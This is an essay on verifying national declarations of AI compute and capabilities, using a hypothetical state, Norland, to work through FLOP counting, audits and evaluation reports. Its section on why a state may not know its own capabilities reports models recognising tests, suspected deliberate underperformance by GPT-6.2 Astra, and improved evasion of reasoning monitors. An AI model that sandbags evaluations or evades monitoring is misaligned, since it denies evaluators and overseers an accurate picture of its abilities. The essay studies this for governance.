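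The date of the count matters because stocks grow quickly. The combined capacity of AI chips from all the main designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. A state that kept pace would end the year with more than three times the capacity it declared in January. The form should therefore also ask for deliveries by quarter.

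Converting chips into H100-equivalents also requires choosing a measure of performance. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. By this measure, a chip with 2.5 times the speed counts as 2.5 H100s. But the speed of running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, and the same chip might replace four H100s for that purpose. If the company owned 40,000 of these chips and 50,000 H100s, Norland could honestly declare either 150,000 H100-equivalents or 210,000. It would be safer for each state to list its chips by type and leave the conversion to the Secretariat, which can apply the same ratios to every state.

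### Two ways to count a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for developers to count FLOP under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve, called *utilisation*. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer does this calculation for each period and adds up the results.

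Suppose Norland's defence ministry trains a model on all 30,000 of its chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

30,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The model clause, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would cover this run within ten days. If the threshold were 10^26, the figure in California's law, the ministry would not have to give notice of the run unless training continued for another week.

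Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for engineers to replace broken parts, and an official who has only a record of chip-hours must guess how much of that time was useful. The ministry's run comes to 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples. A neighbour that used the Commission's assumption could accuse Norland of hiding a notifiable run even though the ministry had calculated honestly.

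The top speed can mislead too. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so if the ministry trained with those at the same utilisation, its run would come to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines count every operation equally regardless of precision, which keeps the rule simple, although an 8-bit operation does less work. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high again, which assumes that the chip can skip half the operations because they involve zeros. Training runs can rarely use this shortcut, so the form has to specify which speed to use.

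The architecture-based method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text on which the developer trains the model. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. If the ministry's model has 1 trillion parameters and learns from 15.5 trillion tokens, the result is again 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

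This approximation suits only some large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many current models use only a small part of the network for each token. If the ministry's model used only 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, the run would take 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and an official who entered the full trillion would overstate the compute tenfold.

An official with access to both sets of records should use both methods. If the token count gives 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the chip records, at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, give 1.4 × 10^26, then either the true utilisation was about 27 per cent or someone has left out part of the training. The official needs the raw records to make this comparison. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed by the operations the chips could have performed, so a utilisation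 figure supplied by the ministry depends on the ministry's own count of operations and cannot be used to check that count.

The guidelines let developers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. For the ministry's run, that margin gives a range of 6.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the 10^26 threshold. Drafters can address this by basing the duty on the upper end of the range. Any run estimated at more than 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP would then be notifiable, including some that turn out to be below the threshold.

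A developer that notifies the Commission must give the figure in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it arrived at it. Two figures are about right for a 30 per cent margin, since a third figure would be noise. An international form should also ask for the number in a format such as 9.3E25, because raised digits often disappear when people copy text between documents, turning 10^25 into 1025. The form should avoid the abbreviation "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.

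### What belongs in the count

So far the ministry has counted only the main run, but developers now use a lot of compute in later stages. In *reinforcement learning*, the stage that rewards a model for solving problems correctly, much of the compute is used to generate the model's attempts. A definition of training that covered only adjusting the model's parameters would exclude that compute.

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines specify many of the details, including how to treat synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for use in training.

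| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and the developer's own later fine-tuning | Yes, even after release |
| Producing private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Producing synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Testing the model | No |
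| Failed experiments from which only people learn something | No |
| Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |

Suppose that after its main run, the ministry uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^24 for producing synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. This takes its chips about 20 more days and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the higher threshold. If the ministry counted only the main run, it would report nothing.

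The declaration must include the chip-hours used by failed runs, but a model's compute count includes only compute that contributed to that model. If the ministry abandons a run after 4 × 10^25 FLOP and starts again from nothing, the new model's count begins at zero. If it restarts from a saved copy, the compute behind that copy counts. The training and research line must still include the 28 million chip-hours used by the failed run, which make up a tenth of the site's year. The failed run was also notifiable in its own right under the model clause, because it had passed 10^25 FLOP.

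The most doubtful exclusion is the parent model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for far fewer FLOP. The AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may never learn of a parent that stays in the laboratory. The model clause closes most of this gap because it applies to runs whether or not anyone releases the result. It doesn't help when the ministry distils a foreign company's model, since Norland then has no large run to report. Asking states to name the parent of each military model would cover that case with little extra reporting.

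The guidelines also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Recomputation can increase the arithmetic in a run by up to about a third. Chip records will include it unless someone subtracts it, so two estimates of the same run, both made in good faith, can differ by that much.

### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A fixed threshold can become less useful as training methods improve, even if states agree on how to count compute. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, the ministry could repeat its 90-day run in two years and get a model as capable as one that would take 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The run would still fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the ministry would not have to notify it.

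Meanwhile, routine work crosses the threshold as stocks of chips grow. At 40 per cent utilisation, the ministry needs 96 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If its stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it will need 29 days next year and 9 days the year after.

The European Union already has the problem of an outdated threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the EU threshold for "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP, reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to an update. Companies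 have some reason to prefer keeping an outdated figure, because they plan large runs far in advance and want to know which duties will apply.

The AI Act has a partial remedy. A company whose model passes the threshold can use test scores and details of the model's design to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, a standard that rises as the best models improve. That works for a company that already publishes its scores. But a defence ministry would have to reveal what its model can do to avoid disclosing how much compute went into it, which is a bad trade for anyone worried about secrecy.

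Drafters can move a training threshold as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, but no training threshold will capture what a state does with a finished model. Some models give better answers when they reason for longer, and groups of AI agents can divide up a large task. Both use compute after training. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia says that agents increase demand by calling on a model repeatedly for a single task. The article also reports that the price of time on Nvidia's chips had risen by about 48 per cent in recent months, although supply was growing.

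At 10 per cent utilisation, the 30,000 chips at the ministry's own site could produce 1.5 million tokens a second from the trillion-parameter model, since running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. That is enough for 30,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If the copies spent a month looking for flaws in a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour might worry more about that than about another training run. The work would show up only in the chip-hours for running finished models, and not in the ministry's training FLOP.

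### The data governments can get from companies

Norland's government can read its own ministry's records, but it depends on the company for information about three quarters of the chips in the declaration. Existing rules for companies give governments little of the information required on the form.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the government learns about compute |
|---|---|---|
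| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | FLOP of models above 10^25 meant for the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Almost nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Almost nothing |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | While in force: runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large clusters |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | In effect since 19 November | Who gets advanced chips, or access to them, in data centres abroad |
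| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Nothing directly |

The AI Act is the only rule now in force that requires developers to report the FLOP of a training run to a government. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking its compute in case the total grows. Free, openly licensed models are not exempt from this duty, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

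The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Later that month, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others covered training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the training-data requests went to more than 30 companies. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so even an EU member's defence ministry could carry out a training run like Norland's without disclosing it.

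The two American state laws concentrate on safety plans and accidents. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn over $500 million a year must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The laws use compute to determine which companies they cover, but don't require those companies to report how much they used. National law could end up with the same approach. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that would adopt recent and pending state laws.

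The United States came closer to a compute register under President Joe Biden. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any such run or cluster that they had or planned to have within six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The essay Keep the Future Human calls for a stricter version, a national database of all runs above 10^25 FLOP by companies operating in the country. Norland would do better to put such a duty in a statute, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day in office.

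The chip rule gives the US government information about data centres in other countries. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of compute. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* puts the limit at 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. Operators must ask customers who owns them, and existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. It also notes an exemption for compute used only to recommend products or videos, a use the department would have to verify.

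ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what its laboratories could use to train the most advanced models. If every state declared only the chips on its own territory, China's declaration would leave out this compute, and most of the rented chips would appear in Malaysia's declaration. ChinaTalk calls its estimates rough, but they are a strong reason to give host and tenant separate lines on the form, as Norland does for its 20,000 rented chips.

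The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would give governments even less. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the short text on 29 September 2026. It recommends four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

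No layer involves telling the government how much compute a company has or how the company uses it. The accord is also too loosely worded to enforce. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points to the words "believe" and "should", which a government lawyer would strike from any binding agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government has not made its rulebook for advanced models public, so outsiders can't tell what else it expects of developers. The accord may still be useful later, because if auditors are going to be inside these companies anyway, asking them to check chip records would cost relatively little.

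### A log of every chip-hour

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report what they use their compute for and have outsiders verify the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and he wants companies to slow that development down. He argues that if a rule delays only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods in small experiments. They can then apply all the improvements at once when the delay ends, and a rival may steal them in the meantime. A company can therefore show that it has slowed down only if it also accounts for its small experiments.

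The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly proposes giving companies incentives to move compute from automated AI research to other work, such as running existing models for customers, if that research passes set risk thresholds. This plan would also require knowing how many chip-hours are used for each purpose. A treaty that requires only disclosure could use the same records without relying on Lifland's argument for slowing down.

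*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would keep these records. The company logs every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also identifies the code and data, and links to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For a running model, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used in training. The company also keeps the text of the exchange, unless it has promised the customer not to store it. One entry for Norland's ministry might cover a week of the main training run and list 30,000 H100s, 5.04 million chip-hours, the name of the engineer in charge and the dataset version.

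The company converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the work into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. The most important category is "capabilities" research, which is any work that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The others are research with little such effect, serving customers, checking for misuse, and idle chips. In an invented example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, 4 per cent on other research, 19 per cent on serving customers, a further 2 per cent on serving them in ways that also produce training data, and 4 per cent on checking for misuse, with 7 per cent left idle.

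Every two weeks or so, the company publishes these shares, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random so that a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misfiled project. If the true share is 2 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Detecting the misfiling also depends on someone recognising the project from its description.

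According to Lifland, an auditor then has to establish that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it says it did, and that it has no other compute. Finding undeclared chips takes different tools and is part of verifying declarations in general. Dean and Larsen want companies to face real liability for false reports of how they used their compute, for instance by making the figures part of their financial disclosures. As a start, they suggest putting the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires. They expect directors who face liability to order careful checks of their own. That incentive would be weaker in Norland's defence ministry, which has no shareholders to sue it.

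Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Research is hard to classify, and staff under pressure to meet a target may stretch a category without lying outright. Compute bought from another firm may not appear in the log. Managers might deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the managers. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. Nobody has yet tried the system at full scale, so this figure is better treated as a design target than as a measured error rate.

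### What 6 per cent means for Norland

If auditors could account for all but 6 per cent of Norland's compute, the missing part would be equivalent to 12,000 of its 200,000 chips. Over a year at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform

12,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The compute that could go missing from Norland's accounts as a whole exceeds the ministry's entire 90-day run and is 15 times the threshold in the model clause. The European Commission's margin of 30 per cent is five times as large in percentage terms, but it applies to one run at a time. For the ministry's run, it amounts to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Norland's accounts could miss.

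The comparison probably exaggerates what Norland could hide. Some of the error would come from honest mistakes spread over many projects, and a state can't easily train one large model on spare chips scattered in small numbers. If the 6 per cent applied to each site separately, the defence site could hide 1,800 chips. Those chips could still perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for a notifiable run.

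Under a percentage limit, the largest states can also hide the most chips. A country with 2,000 chips could leave 120 unaccounted for, and those would take more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A country with 5 million could leave 300,000 unaccounted for, which is more than Norland has. Negotiators should therefore set the permitted error as a number of chips. If they chose 1,000 H100-equivalents, to match the facility threshold in the model clause, Norland's auditors would have to account for 99.5 per cent of its compute, a much harder standard than the one Dean and Larsen think they can meet.

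## Reporting what AI systems can do

Even if auditors accounted for all of Norland's chips, its neighbours would still not know what the models trained on them can do. They might learn this from a capability evaluation, but testers often reach different conclusions about the same model, and the most informative results tend to be the ones a government most wants to keep secret.

### What a capability report would contain

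A score means little without the conditions behind it. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November 2026, it put the model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the two models ran at different effort settings, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. A reader can allow for this only because OpenAI's comparison was public. For the trillion-parameter model that Norland's defence ministry trained, a useful report might look like this:

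| Item | Norland's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The version saved on 20 June, including later fine-tuning |
| Tests | 60 attacks on copies of power-grid control systems |
| Tools and effort | Standard hacking software; ten attempts at each task; up to $500 of compute per attempt; six weeks of work by four engineers to improve the set-up |
| Results | 41 of 60 tasks solved |
| Uncertainty | 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 57 to 80; signs in nine tasks that the model recognised a test |
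| Planned use | Finding flaws in Norland's own grid |

The report could also include questions about the testing itself, such as whether the ministry had trained the model on the test tasks. Before the release of GPT-5, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, although they came from OpenAI itself.

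The last line of the form is the least reliable because the ministry could redirect the same model to a neighbour's grid in an afternoon.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The best-known general measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Testers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is roughly

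1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.58. The model should then complete a third of 16-hour tasks, but reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds, though this last estimate extends the curve too far to be reliable. A ministry that needs one successful break-in could therefore describe the same model very differently from one that needs a dependable air-defence system.

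*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours by November, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported an earlier trend of doubling about every seven months.

Time horizon estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and that METR's staff call the measure "extremely noisy". *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a different set of tasks, gave the same model about 38 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than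 10 per cent. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour model anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Negotiators could reasonably use time horizons to follow progress, but a fixed limit of, say, 40 hours would be hard to apply.

Tests can also become too easy to show the limit of what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Harder tests are expensive because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. Norland can afford that, but for secret military tasks it would also need specialists with security clearance.

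### Why a state may not know its own capabilities

A model's score depends on how many attempts and how much money testers allow it. If the ministry's model breaks into a system in 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. An official could honestly report either figure. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared their progress with what people achieve for the same cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the models were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. A tester who spent $1,000 might therefore conclude that the best model beat a human engineer, but would conclude the opposite after spending $10,000.

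Some models also recognise tests, and may then behave differently. OpenAI stated in its system card, the document describing a new model's tests, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding but gives no rate for either model, and without a rate nobody can correct the scores. The correction could be large. Suppose Norland's model can solve 80 per cent of the tasks it is given, but recognises 40 per cent of them as tests and solves only 20 per cent of those. The ministry would then measure a score of 56 per cent instead of 80.

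Outside testers disagreed about the same model's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements since GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio found mixed results, while OpenAI's own tests found little change. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed, but differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. In 2025 METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that it probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. That check is becoming less reliable, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

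A model can also do well on tests and badly at work. A computer can score most of METR's tasks, and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no other agents and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's real research, agents working alone completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time are 33 to 41 times as long on benchmarks as in real work at OpenAI and Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch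 expects of its employees.

This gap is probably smaller for hacking than for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Hacking fits that description because a break-in either works or it doesn't. Norland's neighbours therefore shouldn't be much reassured if a model does poorly at office work.

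Engineers' estimates of how much an AI system helps them cannot replace testing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had access to the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. One person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

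### Three forms of report

Norland could publish its models' scores, say only whether a model has reached an agreed danger level, or promise to notify others when one does.

| Form | What a rival learns | How a state could game it | How others could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | What the model does well and badly | Choose easy tests, allow little effort or train on the test tasks | Assume that every ten-point rise is an equal gain |
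| Yes or no | Which side of the line the model is on | Test badly near the line, or exploit vague wording | Take "no" to mean harmless |
| Promise to notify | Roughly when the model crossed the line | Avoid testing, so that there is nothing to notify | Take silence to mean "no" |

Raw scores reveal the most. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, yet Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that outsiders mostly couldn't judge their data. A defence ministry has more to lose from such disclosure than a company. If Norland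 listed its 41 successes by type of control system, its neighbour would know which equipment to replace.

Rivals might also learn less from the scores than they think. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can usually rank two models but can't show how much better one is than the other. A rise from 68 to 78 per cent might come from a few easy tasks or from an ability that makes every power grid in the region vulnerable.

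Companies already give yes-or-no answers about whether their models reach set capability levels. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for AI self-improvement, while the smaller Sol model doesn't meet the self-improvement level. These answers are unclear when the levels are vaguely defined. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have crossed it. "Dramatic" is as vague as "significant" in trade law. Even a threshold of exactly twice the previous speed wouldn't have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it, because METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

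For Norland's model, the treaty could set the level at solving half of the 60 grid tasks under the conditions in the form. The model solved 41, and the whole range of 57 to 80 per cent is above that level, so the answer is "yes". If it had solved 33, the range would have been about 42 to 68 per cent, which includes the level. The form should include an "uncertain" option for such cases, and other states should treat it as a "yes". From Norland's "yes", the neighbour learns that Norland can probably attack a grid, but not how. That is still a serious disclosure, and a "no" could be just as damaging to a state that deters attack by keeping others unsure of what it can do.

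A promise to notify is less discreet than it seems, because neighbours who believe Norland is testing can infer a "no" from its silence. A notice also reveals more than a yearly answer. If it arrives a week after Norland reports the end of a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival learns how much compute was enough to produce that ability. The bigger weakness is that a ministry can avoid having to notify by never testing. The treaty should therefore require tests within 30 days of the end of every notifiable run and after any major change to the model or its tools. If Norland has not tested, it should have to say so openly.

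I would combine the last two forms. Norland would report each year, yes or no, whether its AI systems had reached each level, and would give notice within days if a system crossed one. It would keep the raw scores within the country.

### How governments score their own readiness for epidemics

Governments already report on their own abilities under the International Health Regulations. Every year, they score their readiness for epidemics on a form that has had 35 indicators since 2021, each with five levels. A government can also invite a Joint External Evaluation, usually every four or five years, in which foreign and domestic experts score similar indicators. In Sierra Leone, officials from several ministries meet for two or three days to weigh the evidence in groups and agree on the self-scores together, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National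 Action Plan*.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-scores and external scores from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. On a 100-point scale, governments scored themselves an average of 13 points higher than outside teams scored them. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, when 25 of the 28 matched indicators no longer differed significantly. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who work at WHO, think a new scoring scheme with defined steps probably helped. They also suggest that officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity at all, while outside teams want evidence that it works.

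The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the countries differed from period to period and the earliest self-assessment form didn't use the five levels. Every pair of scores also comes from a country that had outside evaluators in the same year, which may have made its officials more careful. And there is no perfect measure to show which score was right.

Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries and adjusted for differences such as age and access to health care. Countries that scored ten points higher on the evaluation had about a quarter fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. Higher-scoring countries had recorded more COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, and higher scores were not associated with fewer deaths at six or twelve months. One reason may be that evaluators checked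 whether policies and systems existed, not whether a country could expand them quickly. Countries that did little testing also missed many of their COVID-19 deaths, which would make their results look better than they were.

*Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19* (Satria and Tsai, 2025) found that across 80 countries in 2021, higher self-scores were associated with a better quality of life, measured by factors such as happiness and economic growth, but not with better control of COVID-19. The review *Learning from COVID-19* does report links between higher self-scores and fewer cases and deaths, though it also found that high scores did not always lead to effective management of the pandemic. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that failing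 to predict deaths doesn't prove the scores invalid. That seems right, since deaths also depend on politics, geography and luck, but a government would be unwise to rely on a high score alone.

The finding about definitions probably carries over to AI, so self-assessments should come closer to what outsiders would find if each danger level has specific steps. The size of the error doesn't carry over, because health ministries tend to overrate themselves, whereas a defence ministry may want to look weaker or stronger than it is. Nobody can therefore simply subtract 13 points from Norland's score. The pandemic results also suggest that tests designed around familiar threats will miss new ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities in its next models but says the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's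 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Government AI institutes could do for AI what the external evaluators do for health. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, founded a network of such institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. Late that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2025, members of the network jointly tested AI agents for risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

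Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and placed it among the most capable models for hacking, according to thezvi. Irregular, a private testing firm, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both findings could be right if GPT-6 Astra was already near the top.

These institutes have tested commercial models, usually with the developer's cooperation. No government has announced letting another country's institute test a military model, and Norland is unlikely to be the first. But its institute and its neighbour's could test the same public model and compare results. If one found that the model solved 30 per cent of the tasks and the other found 60 per cent, they could look for the cause in their tools, budgets or number of attempts. Once they agreed on a method, each could apply it to its own secret models. The neighbour would still have to trust the results Norland reported,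 but it would know how to interpret them.

### Whether to report inputs only

Because capability reports are uncertain, a treaty could omit them and rely on compute, which is easier to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers find many properties of their models difficult to verify. Two honest officials could disagree about whether a ministry's model can disable a power grid, and reporting the answer would help an enemy more than reporting a chip count.

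One objection is that tracking only compute misses gains in efficiency. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain why progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A neighbouring state that monitored only the company's chips would have seen no sign of this acceleration.

OpenAI has proposed reporting perplexity, which falls between compute and capability tests. It measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*,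 Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Microsoft then reported 0.819 for one of its own models on the same code.

Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods that a chip count would miss, but only in the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of the gains had come from later training and from reasoning. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Norland's ministry could also improve its score by training on the test text, unless another state chose the text after training.

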